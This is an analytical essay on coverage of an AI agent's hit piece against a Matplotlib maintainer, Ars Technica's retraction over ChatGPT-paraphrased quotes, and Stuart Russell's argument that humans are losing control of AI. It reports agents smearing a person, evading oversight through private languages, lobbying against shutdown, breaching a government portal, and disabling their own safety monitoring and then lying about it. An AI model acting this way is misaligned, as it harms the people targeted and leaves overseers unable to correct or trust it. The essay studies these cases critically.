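The most serious error in the coverage came from Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter at Ars Technica, which belongs to the magazine publisher Condé Nast. On Friday 13 February, the site ran an article about the hit piece by Edwards and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor. The article linked to Shambaugh's blog and attributed to it sentences he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record".

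### An hour and 42 minutes online

Shambaugh commented under the article that none of the quotations in its second half were accurate. He wrote that they did not appear on the page Ars had linked to and seemed to be AI hallucinations. The Hacker News user usefulposter later found his comment in a web archive copy saved at 4:17 p.m. Eastern time. According to usefulposter, some subscribers accused Shambaugh of being a bot instead of checking the quotations, but two other users who had seen the thread thought the accusation was a joke.

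Ars removed the article five minutes after the archive saved that copy. According to the retraction notice, reproduced in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026), the article was published at 2:40 p.m. and removed at 4:22 p.m. on 13 February. 404 Media also reported that the article came down that Friday. The same afternoon, an Ars staff member confirmed in the site's forum that the site had "pulled the story" and would probably explain on Monday, according to a reader of Shambaugh's blog who copied out the message.

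TheWrap reported instead that Ars took the article down two days later and replaced it with an editor's note. It seems to have merged the removal with the note, which did appear on Sunday 15 February. MediaPost wrongly dated the retraction notice to Friday. 404 Media got only an error page when it tried the article's address on Sunday, so for about two days anyone following a link to the story would have found no explanation.

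### What Edwards did with Claude and ChatGPT

Ken Fisher, Ars Technica's editor-in-chief, confirmed in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that "an AI tool" had generated the quotations and called this a "serious failure of our standards". Ars did not allow AI-generated material unless it was labelled and shown for demonstration. Fisher had reviewed recent work, found no other cases and considered the incident isolated. He apologised to Shambaugh but did not name the tool or say who had used it.

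Edwards did so later that afternoon on the social network Bluesky, after management had told him to wait until Ars commented. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces his statement. He wrote that he had been ill with COVID all week and was working from bed with a fever on Friday, adding material from Shambaugh's post to a draft from the day before. He tried to extract word-for-word passages from the post for his outline with an experimental tool based on Claude Code. When the tool refused, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words". He put the paraphrases into the article as quotations without checking them against the blog. He wrote that Orland had "no role in this error" and that he himself had asked his boss to pull the piece because he was too sick to fix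 it.

Edwards says the Claude-based tool produced nothing and the false wording came from ChatGPT. The OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, instead treats the two tools as one system that helped to generate the content. The entry is labelled as AI-generated.

Before Edwards explained himself, Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT to fetch quotations from his blog, which blocks AI systems from collecting its text, and that ChatGPT had made some up when it could not open the page. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* combined this guess with Edwards's statement and reported that the block had stopped Claude. But Edwards said Claude had refused because of the post's content. He then pasted the post into ChatGPT himself, so ChatGPT had the actual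 text.

Edwards thought the first tool had refused because the post described harassment. That is plausible, since Shambaugh found that chatbots often broke off when he asked them to research the affair. Two commenters on his blog instead attributed the refusal to a special string of characters that makes Claude stop responding. People angry with MJ Rathbun had been posting the string, and one of the commenters believed that it was on Shambaugh's blog as well as in the agent's GitHub threads. A tool that read the string along with the post would have refused whatever the post was about. Nobody has shown that the string was on the blog by Friday afternoon.

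Edwards is the only witness to these events and has not published his exchange with ChatGPT. His account makes him look better than the alternative, that he asked a chatbot for quotations and trusted its answer. He also does not explain how a paraphrase ended up in quotation marks. Even so, the invented sentences read like summaries of a text that ChatGPT had seen.

One reader of Slashdot's *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes*, posting as Rei, argued that it was misleading to call the quotations fake, on the grounds that the sentence about the public record accurately summarizes Shambaugh's view. That sentence is fairly close to his view. Another invented passage, which 404 Media singled out, is further off. It has Shambaugh observing mildly that volunteer communities will need new tools and norms, whereas he had written in his actual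 post that "the appropriate emotional response is terror". Readers take words inside quotation marks to be the speaker's own, so even an accurate summary is misleading when presented as a quotation.

Edwards could have checked the quotations in a minute or two by searching Shambaugh's post for each one. Aftermath pointed out that the post was only a couple of pages long and in plain English, and a commenter on Techdirt noted that a newsroom could automate the check.

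### The retraction and the dismissal

The day after Fisher's note, Shambaugh complained that the retraction was too vague. The notice at the article's old address said only that the story "did not meet our standards". He asked Ars to restore the full text and give the specific reason for the retraction, because readers might otherwise doubt the events themselves. He said some already had. It happened again in March, when a reader accused Tom's Hardware of publishing fake news.

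Fisher's note was more specific than the notice, but it didn't identify the false sentences or include confirmation that the attack on Shambaugh had really taken place. Jim Salter, a former Ars writer whose remarks a reader copied into the comments at Techdirt, called the removal a "panic delete". He cited guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises scholarly journals, and wrote that best practice would be to keep the original available with its errors clearly marked. Another reader defended Ars, arguing that a falsified article should not stay up and that two or three days was a reasonable time to wait for an explanation over a holiday weekend with the reporter ill. Salter's approach would have kept the false quotations in circulation with labels, but they also survived the deletion in archived copies, where they were unlabeled.

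On 27 February, Aurich Lawson, Ars's creative director, closed the readers' discussion. He announced that the review was complete, that Ars had taken "the appropriate internal steps", and that it would publish a guide to its use of AI in the coming weeks. By the next day, Edwards's biography on the site was in the past tense. In *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Dupré reported that Ars had dismissed Edwards.

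The evidence for a dismissal rather than a resignation is weaker than the headlines suggest. Dupré wrote that Futurism had "confirmed" the dismissal but did not say how, and TheWrap credited Futurism with the news. Ars and Condé Nast did not reply to Dupré, and Edwards said he could not comment. But none of them denied it, and a forced departure fits the sequence of events.

Readers disagreed about whether Edwards deserved to be fired. Salter thought that publishing invented quotations had to be a firing offence, even the first time, though he expected Edwards's career to recover. A Techdirt commenter called Bloof thought dismissal was an overreaction to a single mistake. Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* (2026) put much of the blame on media owners who push AI into newsrooms while giving reporters too little time off. The criticism about pushing AI fits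 this case poorly, because Ars prohibited the way Edwards used it. The point about time off fits better, since Edwards was finishing the story with a fever when a colleague could have taken it over or it could have waited until Monday.

### False words, false facts and misleading frames

A quotation is fabricated if the person quoted didn't use those words, even if everything in it is true. The sentence about the public record is an example. Checking a quotation means looking for its words in the source.

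Techdirt's article on the dismissal contains several factual errors that don't seem to come from a chatbot. It says Edwards had the flu instead of COVID and repeats the claim that "site code" blocked Claude. The most important error is about Rathbun. Techdirt's first article said the operator "likely" prompted the agent, but the second stated as fact that a coder "had his AI agent create an entire smear campaign". Techdirt gave no evidence for this and did not mention the operator's denial.

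The Wall Street Journal's article on the incident was mostly accurate, but its headline about bots that "start bullying humans" presented one disputed post as a trend. An editor can delete a false quotation or change "flu" to "COVID", but a misleading frame is harder to correct because it can exaggerate what happened even when every statement is true.

Edwards lost his job over the invented quotations, but a reader who believed them would have been only slightly misinformed about Shambaugh's opinions. Techdirt's sentence about the operator was also more harmful, because anyone who believed it would have thought the main open question in the affair was settled.

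### Summaries written by machines

Several websites published accounts that appear to be machine-written, and their errors are larger. AI Tools Aggregator's *AI Agent Publishes Hit Piece on matplotlib Maintainer After PR Rejection* puts Matplotlib's monthly downloads at 1.3 billion, ten times Shambaugh's figure. It also says unnamed "researchers" called the incident the first of its kind, but that claim came from Shambaugh, the target of the attack.

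The same page puts quotation marks around sentences that neither Shambaugh nor the agent wrote. It changes the agent's accusation that he was protecting "his little fiefdom" to "his turf", and "insecurity, plain and simple" to "Simple insecurity". Translation may explain both the altered quotations and the wrong download figure. Chinese, Japanese and Korean count large numbers in units of 100 million, so 130 million is 1.3 of those units, which a careless translator can easily turn into 1.3 billion. Quotations translated into another language and back also tend to come out with different wording but the same meaning.

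Atoms' *When Algorithms Go Rogue* (14 February 2026) describes an incident that never happened. The victim, whom a heading calls "Shamir", has a personal assistant named Sham with access to his email and private notes. Sham publishes an article on the victim's own blog accusing him of plagiarism, and cites an invented editor as support. The victim feels a "profound sense of violation" and takes the article down. Matplotlib, the pull request and MJ Rathbun do not appear in the story.

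The second half of the page is much better, with a recognisable summary of the Hacker News discussion, including the complaints about Ars Technica's hallucinated quotations. A likely reason is that the system could read Hacker News but not Shambaugh's blog. It would then have had little more than the title of his post and the address, theshamblog.com, from which it could have derived both "Sham" and "Shamir". If so, the AI at Atoms could not open his page and invented its contents, which is what Shambaugh had wrongly guessed happened at Ars.

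ClawdBytes, a site about OpenClaw, credited Tom's Hardware for the story and said the attack had happened "this week", though Tom's Hardware had covered it more than a month late. It also concluded from the agent's apology that the accusations against Shambaugh were "entirely unfounded". The apology cannot show that, and the agent was right about why Shambaugh had closed the pull request.

### Who answers for a false story

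Shambaugh interpreted the Ars episode in two ways, a few days apart. In his second post, he presented it as the danger he had just warned about when he wondered what another AI would make of the hit piece. Now an AI had produced false information about him, and a major news outlet had made it "part of the persistent public record", a phrase he took from the invented quotation.

According to the same post, he was worried because hiring, journalism, law and public debate all depend on the assumptions that a reputation is slow to build and hard to destroy, and that people can trace an act to whoever committed it. Easily produced, anonymous, machine-written accusations undermine both.

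By his third post, he regarded Ars as an example of "these systems working". The site corrected the false quotations because it knew they damaged its credibility, and its readers knew whom to blame and how to press for better. He argued that nothing similar could restrain Rathbun, which had no conscience, fixed identity or traceable owner, and therefore no reputation to give it an incentive to tell the truth.

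The contrast is real, but he overstated it. A day or so after that post, the operator came forward, made an apology of sorts, published the soul document and shut the agent down. Public anger had evidently reached the operator, whose statement, as quoted by Shambaugh, includes the line "I'm sure the mob expects more, okay I get it." "Untraceable" was also too strong. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic group but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. A court could probably have learned more from GitHub or from the companies that supplied the agent's models.

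Those companies could also have cut off the agent's access. Slashdot reported that Rathbun was blogging about a pull request that would make it choose between deleting its criticism of Shambaugh and losing access to OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. It is unclear whether OpenRouter was involved, since anyone can open a pull request and pranksters were sending the agent other pull requests. Losing one supplier might not have stopped the agent for long, because its operator used several.

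Still, the operator faced far milder consequences than Edwards did. Edwards's name was on the article when it was published, and any editor who considers hiring him can look up what he did. The operator chose when to speak and what to disclose, gave no name, left the hit piece online, and could start another agent the next day without anyone connecting the two. Rathbun had apologised within about a day, sooner than Ars did, but lost nothing by doing so.

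The two cases differ mainly because Ars publishes under its own name and the operator did not. A person who posts anonymous accusations by hand also has no reputation at stake, while a company that signs its agent's posts would have one. AI makes the old problem of anonymity worse because an anonymous person no longer has to write each attack. This supports Shambaugh's proposal to make agents traceable to their operators more than it supports the idea that agents are inherently beyond correction.

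The correction at Ars also depended on the victim, Shambaugh, who saw the article within two hours, knew his own text, and had a well-read blog where he could object. The machine-written summaries had no comparable check. The pages about the incident on AI Tools Aggregator, Atoms and ClawdBytes have no named author and no correction.

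## Stuart Russell's argument that humans are losing control

On Wednesday 18 February 2026, a week after the attack on Shambaugh, Stuart Russell cited it to an audience in New Delhi as an example of AI systems acting on their own. Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and co-author of the field's standard textbook. SCAI's *Stuart RUSSELL*, a biography for a conference in Singapore, lists his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, subtitled "AI and the Problem of Control". He had been making his argument about losing control of AI for years before MJ Rathbun existed.

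### Two summits in one week

Russell spoke at an NDTV event at the ITC Maurya hotel. The Indian government's five-day AI Impact Summit, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi had opened on the Monday, was under way at another venue, Bharat Mandapam. NDTV (2026) explained in one live blog entry that the two events coincided, but in another described itself as hosting the "India AI Impact Summit 2026 on its third day". The next day, Kerala Kaumudi understandably confused the two events, reporting that Russell had spoken on a private channel's programme "at the India AI Summit".

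Russell had also attended the government's summit. In an interview there with the news agency AFP, which Japan Today and NDTV carried, he accused governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth. One of the risks he named was "AI systems themselves taking control", with human civilisation as collateral damage. Bove (2026) reported the warning to Fortune's readers in the United States in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, published on the day of the NDTV event.

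In the AFP interview, Russell described a takeover as something that might happen. At the NDTV event, he made the stronger claim that people seemed to be losing control already. That claim needs evidence about the present, which the Rathbun case appeared to provide.

### The headline and the order of the talk

NDTV's *We Are Losing Control* puts those words in quotation marks in its headline. The closest words it quotes from Russell are "We seem to be in the process, today, of losing control." The headline mainly drops "seem", his only hedge, since "in the process of losing" and "are losing" mean much the same. Hindustan Hindi News' *Humans Are Losing Control* (2026), a blog's copy of the same report, has a slightly different headline, also in quotation marks. NDTV may have changed its headline during the day.

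NDTV altered the argument more by rearranging it. Its report opens with the attack on Shambaugh and ends with the sentence about losing control, which makes the sentence read as a conclusion drawn from the attack. A second NDTV report on the same talk, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, suggests a different order. In it, Russell first discusses whether people can keep power over more capable machines, then says that humanity seems to be losing control, and only then turns to "some very significant and disturbing developments" of the last week or two. Moltbook was "one of them", and the attack on Shambaugh was probably another. Russell began his comment on the emails he said he had received from AI systems with "Again", so it came after one of these examples.

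If that is right, Russell made two arguments. The first is that people will probably lose control if the major AI companies succeed in building the machines they want, which would be more intelligent than people, because intelligence gives people their power over the world and nobody knows how to keep power indefinitely over something more powerful. The second is that the loss of control has already begun, because AI systems attack people, start religions and demand rights without anyone telling them to, and their makers don't understand them.

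Russell's first argument doesn't depend on Rathbun. Madhyamam's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation* left out the attack without weakening its account of his reasoning about the future. But the article exaggerated other points. Russell said one chief executive had privately told him that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it would make governments regulate, but Madhyamam attributed this view to "some executives". Russell also said that agents on Moltbook were "proposing" to talk in a language people couldn't understand, which Madhyamam described as systems "attempting to evade human oversight".

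Kerala Kaumudi instead built its report around the attack and added that AI was "surpassing human capabilities". It also wrote that humanity had no answer for how to "regain" control of AI, where NDTV used "retain". The change turns a fear that humans will lose control into a claim that they already have.

### "Not something that any human being told him to do"

Russell said that an AI system had smeared a man "in revenge" for rejecting its code, and that this was "not something that any human being told him to do". He introduced the project as one where submitted code "gets vetted for quality", so his listeners would have gathered that the code had failed a test. Shambaugh had closed the pull request because an AI agent sent it, without a technical review.

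The operator's statement appeared on about 17 February, the day before Russell's talk and perhaps only hours before it. Until then the public had no firsthand account of the agent's instructions. Russell may have seen the statement, or he may have relied on the first week's press coverage, much of which treated the agent's autonomy as settled. Shambaugh's estimate that the agent had probably acted without direction, at odds of three to one, was not published until a day or two after the talk.

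The operator's statement supports Russell if he meant only that nobody ordered this particular attack, since the operator denied doing so. But a listener could easily have taken him to mean that human instructions played no part in the behaviour, and the statement is evidence against that. The soul document that came with it told the agent not to let people "bully or intimidate" it, and the operator admitted telling the agent to answer comments without asking. Russell does not mention an operator in either NDTV report.

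He also didn't need the stronger meaning. An attack that a careless operator made more likely is still worrying. It just isn't mysterious.

### Religion and secret languages on Moltbook

Russell's other recent example was the social network Moltbook. He said AI systems there were "already inventing their own religion", complaining that humans were watching them, and proposing a private language to avoid being spied on.

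Doubts about this were public well before he spoke. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a Tsinghua University study dated 12 February, reviewed other investigators' findings. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone and that about 17,000 human accounts ran its supposed 1.5 million agents. 404 Media found that the same flaw let people post as any agent they chose. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist on the site.

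Li then tried to measure how much of the rest came from people. On Moltbook, OpenClaw agents woke at set intervals of four hours or more, looked at the site and decided whether to post. A person who prompted an agent broke this rhythm. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one that posts after gaps of one, one and ten hours scores above 1. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

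By this test, 54.8% of the accounts were human-influenced, 15.3% were autonomous, and the rest were in between. Shambaugh cited the first figure, as 54%, when he estimated the chance that a person had been posing as MJ Rathbun. It is a share of accounts, not of Moltbook's activity as he described it, and it covers only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. Li had to leave out the other 82%. The human-influenced group has about 5,400 accounts, just under a tenth of all accounts in the data, and its typical member posted less than half as often as an autonomous one. Shambaugh added that he was unsure whether the figure meant people prompting agents or people doing more of the work by hand, which can't be distinguished in the study either.

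The estimate is also unstable. In a version dated five days earlier, Li put the human-influenced share at 36.8%. Li then added several days of data, raised the minimum from three posts to five, and stopped counting comment times. In the earlier version, Li reported that accounts with irregular timing also had more promotional content and more owners without Twitter followers, which seemed to confirm the method. Both connections disappeared in the later version.

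That left one main check. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's login, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened were irregular ones. Li took this as confirmation that people were running them. But every owner had to log an agent back in by hand, so the early return may only show which owners were paying attention. Li is also inconsistent about what happened, writing in one place that human-run agents came back first and in another that the regular ones did, because they needed no manual work. (Even the length of the shutdown is doubtful. Li calls it 44 hours, but the start and end times given in the study are about 68 hours apart.)

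The study is more useful on Russell's specific examples, because Li looked for the first account to post each of six famous themes. The religion, Crustafarianism, began on 29 January with an announcement that "The Church of Molt is open" and that 63 seats for prophets remained. The account behind it posted irregularly, and Li thought the joke sounded human. Li couldn't classify the first account to post about a secret language, and that theme declined less than any of the others after the shutdown, so Li called the evidence mixed. None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account. This makes the religion a poor example of spontaneous behaviour, though it doesn't prove that a person wrote the founding post.

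Other writers were more doubtful that the agents were rebelling than that they were acting on their own. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* looked at one of the site's most prominent agents and saw "excessive AI loyalty" to its user, perhaps with some direct human control. Newstex's *The agents are real but the hype is not* argued that people influence the bots even when nobody is prompting them, because the models learned from human writing. That writing includes many stories about machines that plot in secret, which a model can easily imitate when it is placed on a website for AI agents with an audience watching. However, Newstex went too far in comparing such a model to a parrot that keeps saying hello, because Rathbun found a way to make real code faster, admittedly with Shambaugh's notes to guide it.

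The Decoder covered a larger study, of roughly 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments, that tested whether sustained contact with other agents on Moltbook changed an agent's behaviour beyond what the model would have done anyway. The researchers found almost no such change and called the site "socially hollow". This suggests that a religion on Moltbook was a theme many agents wrote about rather than a belief they developed together. The result also makes it slightly less likely that Rathbun picked up its "Don't stand down" line from other agents there, although an average over tens of thousands of accounts is weak evidence about any one of them.

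### The emails demanding rights

Russell told the NDTV audience that he receives emails from AI systems that claim to be conscious and demand rights. He called this, too, "spontaneous behaviour by AI systems". The New World reported that he went further at another appearance, saying AI was already lobbying for "political rights" to avoid being turned off.

An email provides even less evidence of its origin than a GitHub comment. It doesn't show the prompt, and the recipient usually can't tell whether an agent sent it unasked, a user told a chatbot to write it, or someone convinced that a chatbot was conscious passed on its words. Some people campaign for AI rights. Anthony Delmar, a commenter on Shambaugh's fourth post, called for AI to have "equal rights as humans" and recommended an organisation that promotes the ethical treatment of "Digital Beings". Someone with those views could use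 an OpenClaw agent to fill a well-known AI safety professor's inbox without any machine acting on its own initiative.

Russell has a better explanation than spontaneity, which is that AI systems imitate people. In the AFP interview he said that companies were "creating human imitators". In November, Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026) reported him as arguing that systems trained on human behaviour acquire a human drive to survive. On this view, a model produces requests for rights because people in its position would make them. Rathbun's post similarly resembles what an angry programmer would write.

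Imitation doesn't make such behaviour safe, because an agent that has learned from human behaviour to resist being switched off is as hard to switch off as one with a will of its own. But imitated behaviour is easier to study, since researchers can change the training text or the assigned role and see whether the demands stop.

### Machines their makers don't understand

Russell said none of this was surprising, because "these are not systems that we designed" and their creators don't understand them. This is largely true of the models. Engineers design the network and choose the training data, but an automatic process then sets billions of numbers inside it, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the model produced one sentence rather than another. It is less true of MJ Rathbun as a whole. People wrote OpenClaw and at least some of the soul document, and a person decided that the agent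 could publish without review, but nobody understands how the model got from those instructions to that post.

People also control many things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone worked out how it reduces pain, because trials and experience had shown what it did. AI companies similarly test how their models behave. But aspirin does the same thing in a trial as in a patient's home, whereas an agent meets situations that nobody tested. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and the blackmail experiments on Claude found signs of this.

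The least disputed part of Russell's argument is that the companies aim to build machines more intelligent than people. OpenAI's charter defines its goal as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Russell added that the companies' leaders see a significant chance of human extinction, and that nearly all of them admit to enormous risk. He said that in private conversations, which nobody can check, they say they wish they could stop. He named only Anthropic's Dario Amodei as having said so in public.

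Russell (2024) gave the principles behind this in *AI*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI. He said people have to plan for systems that exceed human abilities, since almost no one thinks these are impossible, and most people agree that human control is essential. He acknowledged disagreement about how soon such systems will arrive. This disagreement matters more to the claim that control is slipping "today" than to the argument about the future.

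One disagreement is over whether greater intelligence brings power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat the two as separate in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that an extremely capable system may still have little power if people limit what it can reach, and they expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. In *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*, an interview for the Indian news site Rediff (Warrier, 2026), the interviewee similarly argued that people have to make "a long set of decisions" before AI can affect the real world.

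The attack on Shambaugh partly supports this objection. Somebody decided to install the agent, give it a GitHub account and a website, and tell it to stop asking. But those decisions were made days in advance and without any particular post in mind, so when Shambaugh closed the pull request, the agent may have needed no further human decision to publish. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses have good commercial reasons to supervise their AI because errors cost them money, but an anonymous hobbyist running a "social experiment" had hardly any such reasons.

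In a further reply, reported by The New World, Russell said that dictators didn't have giant laser eyeballs that fried whole armies, and "achieved power through speech". An AI system can already talk to billions of people, so keeping it away from weapons would not be enough. Rathbun is a very small example of this. It only published text, and by Shambaugh's rough impression a quarter of the commenters took its side, but the commenters argued online for a few days and Matplotlib didn't merge the code.

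Asked at the same NDTV event whether AI could escape human control, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described his company's view as "a little bit more" optimistic. He pointed to the safety mechanisms OpenAI builds into models before release and to the public institutes that several countries have set up to study AI safety. The operator behind the attack used models from several companies, but whichever one wrote the post had presumably gone through its maker's safety training, so the attack is modest evidence that such mechanisms can fail.

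### What Turing said in 1951

Russell traced the problem of control to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. Turing (1951) presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's talk.

Alan Turing asked his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines were possible. Once machine thinking had started, he thought, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. So at some stage people would "have to expect the machines to take control", in the way mentioned in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

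NDTV's version of Russell's Turing quotation omits the sentence about machines conversing to sharpen their wits. Turing wrote that machines would take control "at some stage", without giving a date, but NDTV's punctuation attaches the phrase to machines overtaking human abilities, which he thought would happen quickly. The omitted sentence would have suited Russell's Moltbook example, although the study that found the site socially hollow suggests that the agents there didn't sharpen each other's wits.

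Russell said of Turing that "we do not yet have an answer to his question". In this talk, however, Turing made a prediction and didn't ask how people might prevent it. He came closer to the question in another BBC broadcast that year, "Can Digital Computers Think?", where he asked "where should we be?" if a machine could think more intelligently than people. He mentioned one possible safeguard, turning off the power "at strategic moments", but said humanity would still feel "greatly humbled". He thought the danger would probably arrive within a thousand years, if at all.

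Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant these remarks. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, called the passage about machines taking control "comic-strip stuff", while others read it as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their status. Citing Turing can't settle whether people are losing control of AI in 2026, but his argument could be good even if he was joking. His remark about the power switch is more useful for judging the Rathbun case, because somebody eventually turned that agent off.

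### A partial answer from Russell

Russell's own work at least begins to answer the question he attributed to Turing. According to The New World, he has said that his textbook missed what he calls the King Midas problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, got his wish, and starved. A machine that pursues a fixed goal has the same problem if its designers leave something out of the goal. It also has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

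Russell's remedy is to design AI systems that remain uncertain about their goals, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), a summary of his interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which he wrote with three colleagues, explains why this might help. Suppose a machine is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which is positive if the person would want the action and negative if not. The machine doesn't know U. If it acts without asking, the expected value is E[U]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and the person allows it only when U is positive, the expected value is E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower than either of the others.

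Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would be pleased with a blog post attacking a maintainer, worth +10, and a 40% chance that the owner would be appalled, worth −12. Publishing at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, so the agent would publish if it couldn't ask. Asking first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the owner would stop the post if appalled by it. The uncertainty therefore gives the agent a reason to leave the owner in charge. If the agent were certain that the post was worth +10, it would gain nothing by asking.

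Rathbun's instructions worked against both halves of this. The soul document's line "If you're right, **you're right**!" encourages certainty, and an agent that is certain has no reason to ask. The operator's usual reply, "you respond, dont ask me", meant that asking would have been pointless anyway. Russell's result assumes a person who answers, knows what they want, and loses nothing by being asked. Current language models also aren't built to calculate this way. So Russell was right that nobody has a complete answer, but the attack on Shambaugh better illustrates a person removing a safeguard than a problem nobody knows how to approach.

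### Unsupervised or unstoppable?

Whether humans are losing control depends on what "losing control" means. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by many governments, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The 2026 edition, published about two weeks before Russell's talk, judged that existing systems were not yet capable of this.

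People often use "losing control" to mean much less. A parent who looks away from a toddler in a supermarket has in one sense lost control for a moment, but can still walk over and pick the child up. Similarly, an agent may be unsupervised while its owner could still correct or stop it at any time. Rathbun was such an agent. It apologised after one remark from its operator, and its GitHub account became inactive after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown. His request may not have been the reason, since the operator was already facing a lot of anger, but the shutdown worked. Nobody has reported that the agent copied itself to another computer, hid, or objected. Shambaugh guessed that the operator had been too interested in the experiment "to pull the plug", which assumes that the operator could have stopped it.

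Other people had much less control than the operator did.

| Who | What they could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Rewrite the agent's instructions, send it messages, delete its machine | Sent one remark, let it run for six more days, then shut it down |
| Companies supplying its models | Refuse it their own model | No confirmed report that any did |
| GitHub | Suspend the account, which would not have stopped the agent elsewhere | The profile stayed up, as Shambaugh had asked |
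| Shambaugh | Close its pull request, reply to it, appeal to its unknown owner | The agent apologised; the operator later came forward |

In his first post, Shambaugh stressed that no central actor could shut such agents down, because they run on free software already installed on many personal computers. This is the best argument the case offers for Russell's side. The shutdown depended on the willingness of one anonymous operator. If the operator had ignored everyone, Shambaugh would have had to identify them or persuade several companies to cut the agent off, and it could have kept publishing in the meantime.

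In the ERR interview, Russell also warned that people can strip the safeguards from freely available models, and that nobody can contain the software once it has spread. He suggested that manufacturers build chips with a security lock that users can't remove. An agent running on a freely available model, on its owner's computer, would not depend on any company that could cut it off.

Even so, that agent would have an owner who could turn it off and chose not to. The public would have lost control of it in the way that it lacks control over a person who sends anonymous threats. The serious problem there is finding the people behind the agents and holding them responsible, and tracing agents to their operators would do much to solve it. Loss of control in the Safety Report's sense is worse, because finding the owner would not help.

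The case does support a weaker claim, that people can give up control gradually by giving agents more access and checking them less, while keeping the formal power to intervene. Rathbun's operator had complete authority over the agent and found it easier not to use it. If Russell meant this by "in the process of losing control", this careless hobbyist is a fair example of how it happens, though one case doesn't show how common it is.

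### Later incidents in 2026

By autumn other prominent researchers were using the same phrase. Bengio told AFP in September that humanity was "losing control" of the technology, which needed guardrails like those on nuclear weapons (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). AFP added that workers had been resigning from major AI companies with warnings about threats to human life.

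Russell returned to Delhi in November for the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) then said that his warning about agents "rings true", citing events at OpenAI and Anthropic rather than MJ Rathbun as evidence.

The newer evidence is considerably better. In October, Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In one June incident, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the government didn't hear of it until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

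Two further cases are more directly about control. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

These incidents support Russell's argument in ways the attack on Shambaugh couldn't. OpenAI is a named company with records of what its agents did, so the evidence doesn't depend on an anonymous operator's word. It also has strong reasons to supervise its agents and plenty of money to do so, which answers the objection that only careless amateurs let them misbehave. Its lack of an explanation is good evidence for Russell's claim that the makers of these systems don't understand them. An agent that interferes with monitoring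 also makes it harder for people to notice the next problem, whereas Rathbun published everything it did on a blog.

These cases still fall short of the Safety Report's definition. OpenAI found and described them and kept running its systems, and nobody has reported an agent that the company couldn't stop. The count of 19 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out, or how many incidents went unnoticed or unpublished. But for anyone arguing in December 2026 that control is weakening, agents that tampered with their own supervision at a leading AI company are a better starting point than a blog post about Matplotlib.
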